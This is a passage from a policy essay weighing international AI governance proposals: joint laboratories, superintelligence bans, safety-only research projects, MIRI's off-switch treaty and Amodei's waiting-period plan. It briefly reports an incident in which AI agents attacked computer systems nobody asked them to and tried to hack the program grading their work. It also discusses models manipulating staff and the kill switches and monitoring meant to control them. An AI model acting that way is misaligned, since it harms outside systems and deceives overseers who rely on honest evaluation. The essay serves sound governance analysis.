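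### Later versions, and what supporters want now

Miotti and Wasil wrote *Taking control* for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They kept MAGIC and its cap of 10^24 FLOP but added a lower "danger threshold". Between the two limits, a company could train a model if it convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. They acknowledged that AI experts do not know how to show this. They also wanted an emergency "kill switch" for halting training runs and withdrawing models from use, with regular drills in which a government might have ChatGPT taken offline for a few minutes. They planned for most major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the summit, which did not happen.

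*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) made the joint research part of a three-step plan. Countries would first pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions to stop rivalry from undoing those laws, and finally develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. The plan included a joint body called GUARD and a ban on its competitors.

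*A Narrow Path* also addresses something close to MacAskill's main concern, by forbidding AI systems to improve other AI systems. To exempt ordinary software, the ban covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. One reader pointed out that this describes nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. The plan therefore combines a general limit on capability with a broad version of the selective rule.

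Miotti, the only author common to all three proposals, now calls for a ban on superintelligence instead of a joint laboratory. His article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in Time in September, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". ControlAI, the campaign group he founded and runs, makes the same demand in *Superintelligent AI*. Under the policy he sets out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement, which its members would enforce with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He says that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI vastly smarter than people. If he is right, a joint laboratory that must prove each step safe would also have to stop well short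 of superintelligence.

A ban on superintelligence affects the order of advances only if it ends at a suitable point. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, was among more than 800 prominent signatories of a 2025 call for a ban. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (RUSI, 2026), he describes a ban that would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public consented, which would put safety first. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban, alongside a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence would then never arrive, so the policy could reorder only the steps leading up to it.

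Other writers place the joint project at a later stage. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which countries would first halt dangerous development. One condition for ending the agreement would be a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines this condition and assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original limits. The project could then devote as much of its effort to safety research as members wanted. But it would reduce the danger only indirectly, would need coordination that may be unprecedented, and could become powerful relative to any one member state.

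Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) suggests several levels of risk instead of one cap. Regulators would license higher-risk AI, only a joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop the most extreme kind until adequate safety measures existed. This would restrict fewer harmless systems than MAGIC would, but officials would need to judge a model's risk before anyone trained it, which they can't do reliably if the argument from uncertainty is right.

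### Why a monopoly would still need rules of its own

Without outside rivals, a project would have one less reason to hurry, but the governments that paid for it would still want results, especially if they joined for the promised benefits. The project could also attract the best researchers and use more chips than any company has today. Without deliberate limits, it might improve capabilities faster than the companies it replaced.

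In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safety rules for a project run by the US government, but takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. She sees one clear advantage in centralisation: the people running a single project could set thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake them. Most of her rules would suit an international project, although a treaty would have to supply the legal authority that she expects from Congress.

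A board of technical experts would have binding authority over safety. It would vote before a training run, after the main stage of training, before the project used the model internally, and whenever staff wanted to give the model more access. Each time, the developers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. These rules are much stricter than those in MacAskill's draft treaty.

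In an emergency, any member of a technical team could have a training run stopped immediately, without waiting for the board, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior staff. The person on duty to carry out requests to stop a run would have no contact with the model, in case it had learnt to manipulate people.

The rules on automated research do the most to protect the order in which advances arrive. The board would have to approve a plan for using AI researchers that limits their authority and sets a hard cap on how much they speed up development. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that a 30-fold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. If 40 people can properly review the work today, the project would need 1,200 at that speed. With only 200 qualified reviewers, it should go no more than five times as fast as today. Even that may be too fast, because more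 capable systems are likely to produce work that takes longer to check.

A speed limit does not by itself give safety research priority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare a list of safety problems for automated researchers, but she does not reserve any of those researchers or chips for that work. A project could obey her limit and still assign nine-tenths of its automated researchers to capabilities. To prioritize safety, it would have to rely on the safety cases, which would make capability staff wait until the safety staff had something convincing to show.

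That wait could be long. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would probably mean pausing. An exclusive project that kept to them would spend much of its time not building the next model. Members would be tempted to lower the standard, particularly if they suspected an outsider was catching up. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress for the project's lack of caution. She would therefore separate the people who estimate rivals' progress from the people building AGI.

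### What would happen to protective AI

The main objection from differential development, made by MacAskill, is that a general cap also delays helpful AI. Under MAGIC, both companies in the earlier example would have to cancel their runs of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which are 3,000 times the cap. Miotti and Wasil accept that a badly set cap would delay some safe AI, although they mistakenly attribute the delay to a cap that is too high rather than too low.

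Much useful AI would still be available under the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues expect systems for medical imaging or fraud detection to continue as before. People could also keep using existing models, as they could under the training limits described in *The Closing Window* (2026). They would give up much less under a cap now than in 2023, because the models they could keep using are far more capable. Developers could build many forecasting and negotiation tools with these models.

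A ban on superintelligence alone might sacrifice even less. One supporter, Johnnie Moore, wants people to rapidly develop powerful tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. But lawmakers would have to define superintelligence narrowly enough to keep such tools legal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit.

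The exclusive project could itself build and release protective systems that need more compute than the cap allows. Hausenloy and colleagues propose something similar for MAGIC. They want it to begin with medical research and narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It would check the results for safety risks and share them with all members. It would move on to powerful general-purpose AI only after that, which is the right order.

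The provision is limited, though. Cures for cancer and longer lives would give countries a good reason to join, but they would not help anyone manage the arrival of advanced AI. The proposal does not ask for forecasting, negotiation or policy tools. It sets no budget or deadline for protective systems, and it lets safety checks block a release without requiring anyone to release anything. Managers would probably release very little if they expected to be blamed for a dangerous release but not for failing to release a useful system. *Taking control* adds only a general duty to distribute the benefits of safe AI. *A Narrow Path* waits until its final phase to develop transformative AI under human control.

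Narrow systems are also poorly suited to some protective uses. Predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined task, but a system that helps governments negotiate needs to know about law, economics, military affairs and the people involved. The best system for that might be a general model of the kind that MAGIC would keep inside the project. Governments could be allowed to send it questions, but the project's computers would have no connection to the internet, so even a forecasting service would need someone to carry the news in and the forecasts out.

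## The case for a joint project that only speeds up safety

Both kinds of project described so far would need the power to stop others from building AI. A safety-only project would need only money, chips and researchers, which governments would pool. It would not delay dangerous capabilities, so it could change the order of advances only by making safety advances arrive sooner.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the general case for this approach in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They argue that anyone who wants better AI forecasts can start building a forecasting system without waiting for others to agree, but delaying an application often takes a consensus, because if one investor drops out, another can step in.

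A safety-only project is easier to start than a ban because it doesn't need a consensus. But a company that wants to automate AI research doesn't need one either, and it will usually have far more money than the people building safeguards. A safety-only project may therefore not be enough on its own.

### What a gain of a few months is worth

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. The gain may be only weeks or a few months if companies already see a profit in the application, but it could be many months or even years if they have neglected it. Even a short gain can matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly, because a remedy may then arrive before the danger it addresses instead of after it.

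Suppose AI agents that can break into most company networks will arrive in 24 months, and AI tools that can repair those networks will arrive in 27. The networks would be exposed for three months. A programme that brought the repair tools forward by five months would deliver them two months before the agents arrive.

Nobody can predict such dates to within a few months, so in practice funding raises the chance that the repair tools arrive before the attackers. Suppose the tools are equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the attackers to two years after them. They come first in 12 of the 36 possible months, or 33% of cases. Speeding them up by five months raises that to 17 in 36, or 47%. This is a large improvement for a modest gain in speed, but the attackers would still come first more often than not.

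Forethought's essay covers a wider range of tools than MacAskill's artificial wisdom. Some would help people anticipate problems, as his would. Others, such as an AI arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees, would help governments cooperate. A third group would counter particular risks by detecting new pathogens, protecting models from theft or automating safety research. The essay warns that tools for cooperation could also help a small group take and keep power, and that those for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

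### How to bring a tool forward

The essay describes four ways to speed up an application. A tool that helps governments negotiate shows how each would work.

To train an AI system to negotiate, developers first need data and a way to grade the results, which is harder for a negotiation than for a game of chess. A project could run mock negotiations in which each side has a secret list of priorities. Graders who knew both lists could calculate how much of the possible joint gain each deal achieved. Developers could then train AI systems to improve that score. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that a prize for better benchmarks may sometimes do more good than collecting data directly.

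Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or build *scaffolding*, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and checks its output. For example, scaffolding could make the negotiating tool test each draft treaty against every party's stated interests. The next generation of models may make these improvements obsolete, but they could still be worthwhile if they came during a crisis or produced data for training later systems.

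As AI does more of the research, the speed of progress on a problem will depend more on how many chips are assigned to it. A joint project could set that number directly. The European Union plans to have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips in each of its new "gigafactories", according to McNeil (2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Reserving a tenth of one site for safety would provide at least 10,000 chips.

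The remaining obstacles have little to do with AI. Diplomats may not use a negotiating tool if it is awkward, if they fear it will leak their instructions, or if their ministry has never approved one. A project can improve the interface, add privacy protections and prepare ministries to adopt the tool. This work seems easy to neglect. A safeguard can exist for years before people use it properly, as with coded locks on nuclear weapons, which the armed forces long resisted.

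### Displaced investment and faster AI

A public programme might achieve nothing if companies would have done the same work anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this will often shrink the gain but won't usually remove it. Private investors may take a year or two to adjust, so public funding could still help if a tool is needed before then. A funder can also choose applications that the market neglects, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biology experiments that have to wait for organisms to grow. A successful demonstration may attract private money instead of displacing it.

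Treaty verification seems a particularly good choice by these standards, since hardly anyone will pay for ways to verify an AI treaty until one exists. Fixing security flaws is a worse choice, because every large company already wants them fixed.

They respond similarly to the worry that new models will make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Funders should aim for gains in the near future, or pay for things that remain useful when the models change. A carefully checked dataset is more likely to remain useful than scaffolding for one particular model.

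The programme might also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think peripheral applications could do this mainly by adding to the excitement about AI and attracting investment, but would partly offset it by drawing talented people away from core AI research. They count any speed-up from applications closer to the core as a drawback. The funder should weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

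In the example of the network attackers, if the programme hastened their arrival by one month, to month 23, the repair tools would still arrive first, in month 22. If it hastened their arrival by three months, to month 21, the attackers would arrive before the tools, and the world would have less time to prepare for everything else.

This problem is worst for automated safety research, which is perhaps the most valuable item on the list. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that automating it early enough could turn an impossible problem into one that can be solved with enough computing power. But an AI that can plan experiments on a model's honesty, write the code and interpret the results can probably do much of the same work on a model's capabilities. A safety-only project could keep such a system to itself, but it could not stop a company from building another one.

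### Why governments would do this together

Even if anybody can speed up a protective tool alone, governments may have two reasons to do it jointly. They could share the cost, though a single large country could afford most of this work. The stronger reason seems to be that they would be more likely to trust the result. The United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese verification system, or China an American one, but both might accept a system that their own engineers had helped to design and test. A forecast of when AI will acquire a dangerous capability would also be more credible if several governments had built the forecasting system.

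In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Kevin Frazier argues for an international body to study AI risks, drawing on the examples of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the UN's climate panel. He criticizes a 2024 US Senate AI plan for putting innovation ahead of investment in risk research. His proposed body is close to a safety-only project.

But rivals can't safely share everything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines whether cooperation on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared safety protocols may be suitable topics. Tests of whether a model can help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are riskier, because they involve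 national security information that a partner could leak. A thorough test can also show an adversary what its designers know about weapons.

Their finding suggests that a joint project could start modestly, with verification research. This research would give neither country a better model, but it would help both check any limits on AI development that they later agreed to. A safety-only project could therefore make a selective or exclusive project more practical, even if it never produced a safer model itself.

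### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Supporters of many kinds of joint AI project have used CERN's name. The post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a catalogue by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, that lists 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects. (The summary comes from a reply to a reader that the post's author wrote with the AI model Claude.) Some supporters want a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, and some want an international institute that tests models for safety. Others want more computing power for Europe, or a joint project that builds frontier models. Of these, only the testing institute would clearly avoid advancing AI capabilities.

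Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once used CERN as a comparison for international coordination on safety research. But the Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a "CERN for AI" that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, which is much closer to the exclusive project.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published the most detailed European version, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025. The proposed institution would study how to interpret AI models and make them reliable, scale up promising methods into advanced systems, build applications for social problems, and develop hardware. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. EU countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada would control it through a board, and two expert boards would oversee its mission and its decisions to scale up or release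 systems. It would do some research in house, where sensitive results are easier to secure, and some through outside teams.

CFG puts trustworthy AI at the centre of its plan, but the project would not work only on safety. Its two basic requirements are that the institution could one day "responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities" on the world's most advanced systems, and that it improves Europe's economic competitiveness and security from the first day. If safety work and a commercial application competed for the same chips, the managers could justify choosing either.

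In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a joint builder of frontier AI with a stricter sequence. A growing coalition of companies and countries would first design chips and data centres secure enough to protect a model from the most capable thieves. It would then work together on safety and agree on a plan for going beyond human intelligence. It would pool its work on capabilities only after that, and eventually distribute the benefits around the world. Brundage calls this the "5-4-5 Plan", after the highest levels on existing scales of security, safety and capability.

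Brundage puts security first because without it, thieves would probably steal whatever the coalition built. He puts safety ahead of capabilities because nobody yet knows how to keep much more intelligent systems aligned with human values. Once the coalition was far ahead of everyone else, it could slow down when safety required it. While it worked only on security and safety, the coalition would be a safety-only project, and governments could agree to that without settling who would control superintelligence. But he expects the steps to overlap in practice, and companies would surely want to know what they would get from the capabilities step before they joined.

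### Where the European money has gone

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", but by late 2026 the Commission had mostly funded other things. The closest programme in name is RAISE, a virtual institute that helps scientists use AI, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes as a "CERN for AI". RAISE has €107 million for a pilot, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025), and the Commission has promised another €600 million to buy researchers computing time at AI gigafactories.

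In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a confederation of European AI research laboratories argues that such initiatives fall far short of CERN. A treaty gives CERN stable funding for decades and independence from companies, individual countries and the Commission. CFG wants RAISE to have a central laboratory with its own research teams, partly because a single site would be easier to secure.

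Most of the rest is meant to help Europe compete. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium won up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs them. In July the Commission offered €10 billion for seven gigafactories and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The German innovation agency SPRIND is running a contest for new European frontier laboratories that offers each team up to €25 million (SPRIND, *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*).

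Von der Leyen seemed to change course in September 2026, when she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to benefit most from it. She also proposed working with partners such as Canada and the UK on model evaluation, verification and early warning (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, 2026). That would be a good start on a safety-only project. But two months later, she said Europe needed €500 billion for AI, including computing power and its own leading models (trend.at, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026). The sum is an estimate of what Europe needs, and the EU has not adopted it as a funding goal, according to EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026).

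### The joint safety programmes that already exist

The Alignment Project is the programme closest to a joint safety fund. The UK's AI Security Institute started it in 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its supporters include government bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funders, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Some researchers also receive computing power, and advice from the institute's staff.

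OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of that money, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Capacity also expected a second round of grants later in 2026. The institute now considers a similar programme unlikely that year, though it plans other academic grants. Such uncertain funding is a weak basis for research that may take a decade. In the UK government's announcement of the project, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

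Ten governments also cooperate through an international network of AI institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK government). The new name describes its work fairly well. In one joint exercise, Singapore, Japan and the UK led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Such tests can show that a model is unsafe in a particular language, such as Swahili, but others have to fix the model.

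Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit laboratory LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It is building an AI designed to be honest instead of acting and persuading, which could serve as a guardrail for other systems (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. The money will go towards an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is probably the closest existing organisation to a safety-only joint project, although it is an independent laboratory that the two governments fund but don't run.

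These sums are small compared with spending on computing. The EU's €10 billion for gigafactories is roughly 50 times the maximum that Canada and Germany promised LawZero, and about 300 times the first round of the Alignment Project. Companies spend even more. CFG notes that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which is more than 2,000 times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

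The comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. Data centres mostly run existing products or train models for customers, and safety researchers can use them too. AI companies also fund their own safety research, which these figures leave out. Even so, the existing programmes are too small to show whether a well-funded safety project would work. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Craig Scott (2026) calls for a response to AI risks on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

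### Would a public laboratory study outdated systems?

More money might not help if a public laboratory worked on outdated models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new laboratory that builds models would remain two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they paused. Its researchers could spend a year learning how to control a system that the companies had already replaced with one that fails in different ways.

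The objection hardly applies to some of the work. Researchers don't need the newest model to design tamper-proof chips, collect data on negotiations or develop the mathematics of verification. The objection applies much more to testing, since results from last year's model may be of little use in assessing this year's.

Testers can avoid the problem if companies give them access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models without building any of its own. But a company can grant access to a finished model and still refuse to let outsiders change how it trains the next one. To try a safety method that has to begin early in training, a joint project would need either a willing company or a model that it trained itself. Chatham House, a London think tank, expects a CERN-like body to need its own data centres, as well as staff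 to manage relations with commercial laboratories.

This difficulty is acute for LawZero. To act as a guardrail, its honest AI must judge what other systems propose to do. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, so the guardrail need not be as capable as the system it checks. But if it were two or three generations behind, it might approve a plan whose danger it couldn't recognise. Bengio also needs people who know how the newest models work. In an October letter, Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. They would bring that knowledge with them, but it would soon go out of date, and the companies would have fewer employees who cared about safety.

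CFG and others reply that a public laboratory could catch up. CFG points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which succeeded with relatively few resources, and argues that newer training methods have given latecomers a better chance. Popa-Fabre and colleagues also think that a group of middle powers could build frontier models. Computing power need not be the obstacle. If each of the 100,000 chips in a gigafactory sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the site would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less computation than that. Matching the companies' algorithms, data and staff would be harder. McNeil notes that Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals.

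A safety-only project that trained frontier models to keep its research current would also defeat its purpose, because it would become another frontier developer, with secrets to protect and members who wanted a return on their money. It would do better to bargain for access to companies' models. Governments could offer companies chips, power or contracts in return for sharing new models before release and trying out the project's safety methods in training. Companies could still refuse, and a project that only funds research could not compel them.

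## The case against a joint project

A research fund cannot compel companies to do anything, so some critics of joint projects think governments should first work on ways to compel them and leave out the joint laboratory. Others would let separate companies keep building frontier AI under rules that slow them down. A third group objects to giving one organisation so much power, however well governments design it.

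### Limits without a laboratory

The bluntest argument against building a joint laboratory is in a 2026 essay that calls a "CERN for AI" a distraction. Its author thinks the world would be safer under one version of the idea, in which the leading companies pause, merge their frontier work and continue in a single project. Hardly anyone asks for this, because it means asking for a pause. The version that governments might fund is a new laboratory that starts well behind the companies and stays there. A centre that only did research would not change the companies' incentives.

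The author would back a merger if a credible one were on offer, but thinks the heads of the frontier companies have far too much ego to agree to one, and expects even Mistral to resist. Creating a new public body is much easier. So governments should first agree on binding *red lines*, limits that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that developers comply.

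An inspectorate has advantages over a joint laboratory. It can be useful without catching up with the leading developers, because its staff don't need a frontier model to count chips, read training records and interview engineers. It doesn't add another developer to the race. Rival countries may also find it easier to admit each other's inspectors than to share their most powerful technology.

The essay's argument depends on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. That is plausible for the next few years but not for the whole period. Inspectors can stop a dangerous model, but making a safe one requires research. If nobody can yet write a full safety case for a very advanced system, as Hastings-Woodhouse says, even a perfectly enforced red line would stay in place until somebody did that research.

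The author also claims that international rules usually develop in this order, with the agreement before the institution, and cites nuclear weapons as an example. But Scher and colleagues date the treaty that established the IAEA to 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the main prohibitions, to 1970. The inspectorate therefore existed for more than a decade before most of the rules it now checks became binding. Governments may not need to settle the red lines for AI before creating an inspectorate.

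### The off switch and the halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, would go much further than red lines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an *off switch*, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere on demand. Barnett and Scher expect governments to eventually use it for a *halt*, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until the field had good reason to think it could continue without catastrophe, which might take decades.

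They argue that people who see no need for a halt should still want the off switch, and they are surely right. An exclusive or selective project would need the same chip tracking and inspectors to find out whether anyone was training in secret, so governments could build most of the off switch before deciding what to use it for.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four futures. They rate the halt low for loss of control over AI, misuse and war, and medium for lasting bad government. They rate a US national project high for every risk except misuse, because it would start an arms race and could end in an authoritarian seizure of power. The other two futures are a lightly regulated industry and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. None of the four is a joint international project. In a later paper, Scher and colleagues mention that others have proposed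 a joint project, but set the idea aside because nobody knows how to align very advanced AI. MAGIC faces the same difficulty.

That paper contains MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's cap, and would exempt no project. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Training a model with a billion parameters reaches the lower limit after about 1.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train.

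Nobody could keep advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap makes sense because 16 chips, at 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one.

### What the treaty forbids researchers to do

MAGIC would have dealt with better algorithms by lowering its cap on computation every year. Scher and colleagues want to stop the algorithms from improving, because a cap that shrinks to a third each year would eventually cover ordinary home computers, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it worked. They worry more about sudden advances, because inspectors could at least anticipate the problem if progress were steady. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation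 needed for a given result 7.2-fold, which is about two years of normal progress at once.

The treaty restricts research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make cheating easier to hide. The second kind includes methods for training one model across many scattered computers, since inspectors look for large groups of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that "restricted" covers both *banned* research and *controlled* research, which people may do under monitoring. Developers could still make AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

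Few policies could do more to reorder AI development than this treaty, which would halt general capabilities while safety researchers kept working. Scher and colleagues clearly want that work to continue, since one of their conditions for lifting the treaty is a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years.

The rules would hinder some of that research, though. In a monitored run, inspectors would check that the developer used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, because a novel method would be evidence of forbidden research. Suppose a team invents a way of training models whose reasoning people can read. The team could test the method freely below 10^22 FLOP. To test it at a more useful scale, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the team would need approval from officials, who would worry that the method also makes models more capable. The team couldn't test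 it at all above 10^24 FLOP.

The plan for enforcing the research ban may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues reason that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments can watch them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. That was reasonable in 2025, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by late November 2026 Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic effect. An inspector learns less from interviewing researchers when software does much of the research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive.

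Supporters of a joint project can answer that the research needed to end a halt has to be done somewhere. A supervised laboratory could try the readable training method at 10^25 FLOP while the ban stayed in force for everyone else. It could also build protective systems that the treaty would rule out along with dangerous ones; Scher and colleagues admit that their plan forgoes beneficial AI. They list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. The disagreement is therefore partly about when to open the laboratory, since MIRI would wait until alignment research has matured, while MAGIC's designers would use the laboratory to advance that research.

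MIRI would answer that any laboratory with an exemption will want to use it, whether or not the safety results justify larger runs. The proposals for joint projects do not rule this out, and the risk is a good reason for an exempt laboratory to start small.

### Pacing separate companies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. His plan is to slow down the existing companies, and it doesn't include a joint laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the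 program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

The September essay sets out three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it. The steps need not happen strictly in that order, and Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

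In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for an American law, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Government or licensed testers could block a release or even a training run. The embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Regulators could stop any model whose capabilities had grown without matching gains in safety and security.

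The waiting period is the most original part of Amodei's plan. He suggests that the law set it at 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports, while Anthropic has begun with 14. During Anthropic's wait, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to build its successor. This is differential AI development without a joint project.

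It also limits the use of AI research agents, which MacAskill's draft treaty does not. Under a waiting period, the company in the earlier example that wanted to build a research agent could train it, but would have to wait two or three months before using it to build a better one. The wait would barely affect the forecasting company, though its system would still be tested if it reached the frontier.

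### How much a waiting period slows things down

A 90-day wait does not delay the next model by 90 days, because the company's older models keep working. Suppose research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of W days, the company does an amount of work that the new model would have finished in W/k days. The delay is therefore

D = W(1 − 1/k).

If a new model makes research one and a half times as fast, waiting 90 days to use it sets research back 30 days, and waiting 14 days sets it back about five. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the same waits set it back 81 days and about 13. So the rule slows research only a little in ordinary times and much more during an intelligence explosion, which is what one would want. However large the speedup, each turn of the feedback loop takes at least as long as the wait, which allows at most about four turns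 a year with a 90-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

The legal version would apply only to models that are *significantly* more capable, so a company could keep the loop running by releasing its progress to its own researchers in steps too small to count. Regulators would need a measure of capability that adds up these steps.

Anthropic has taken other steps that change the balance between capabilities and safety. It put off the main stage of training its next model from November to at least January, moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Amodei wants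 a law because a company that waits alone mostly helps its competitors.

### Should a leading company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is the wrong person to design these rules. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that the concern was not strong enough to make the company postpone its stock market listing. He complains that Amodei consistently asks for regulation that favours Anthropic, such as making everyone adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

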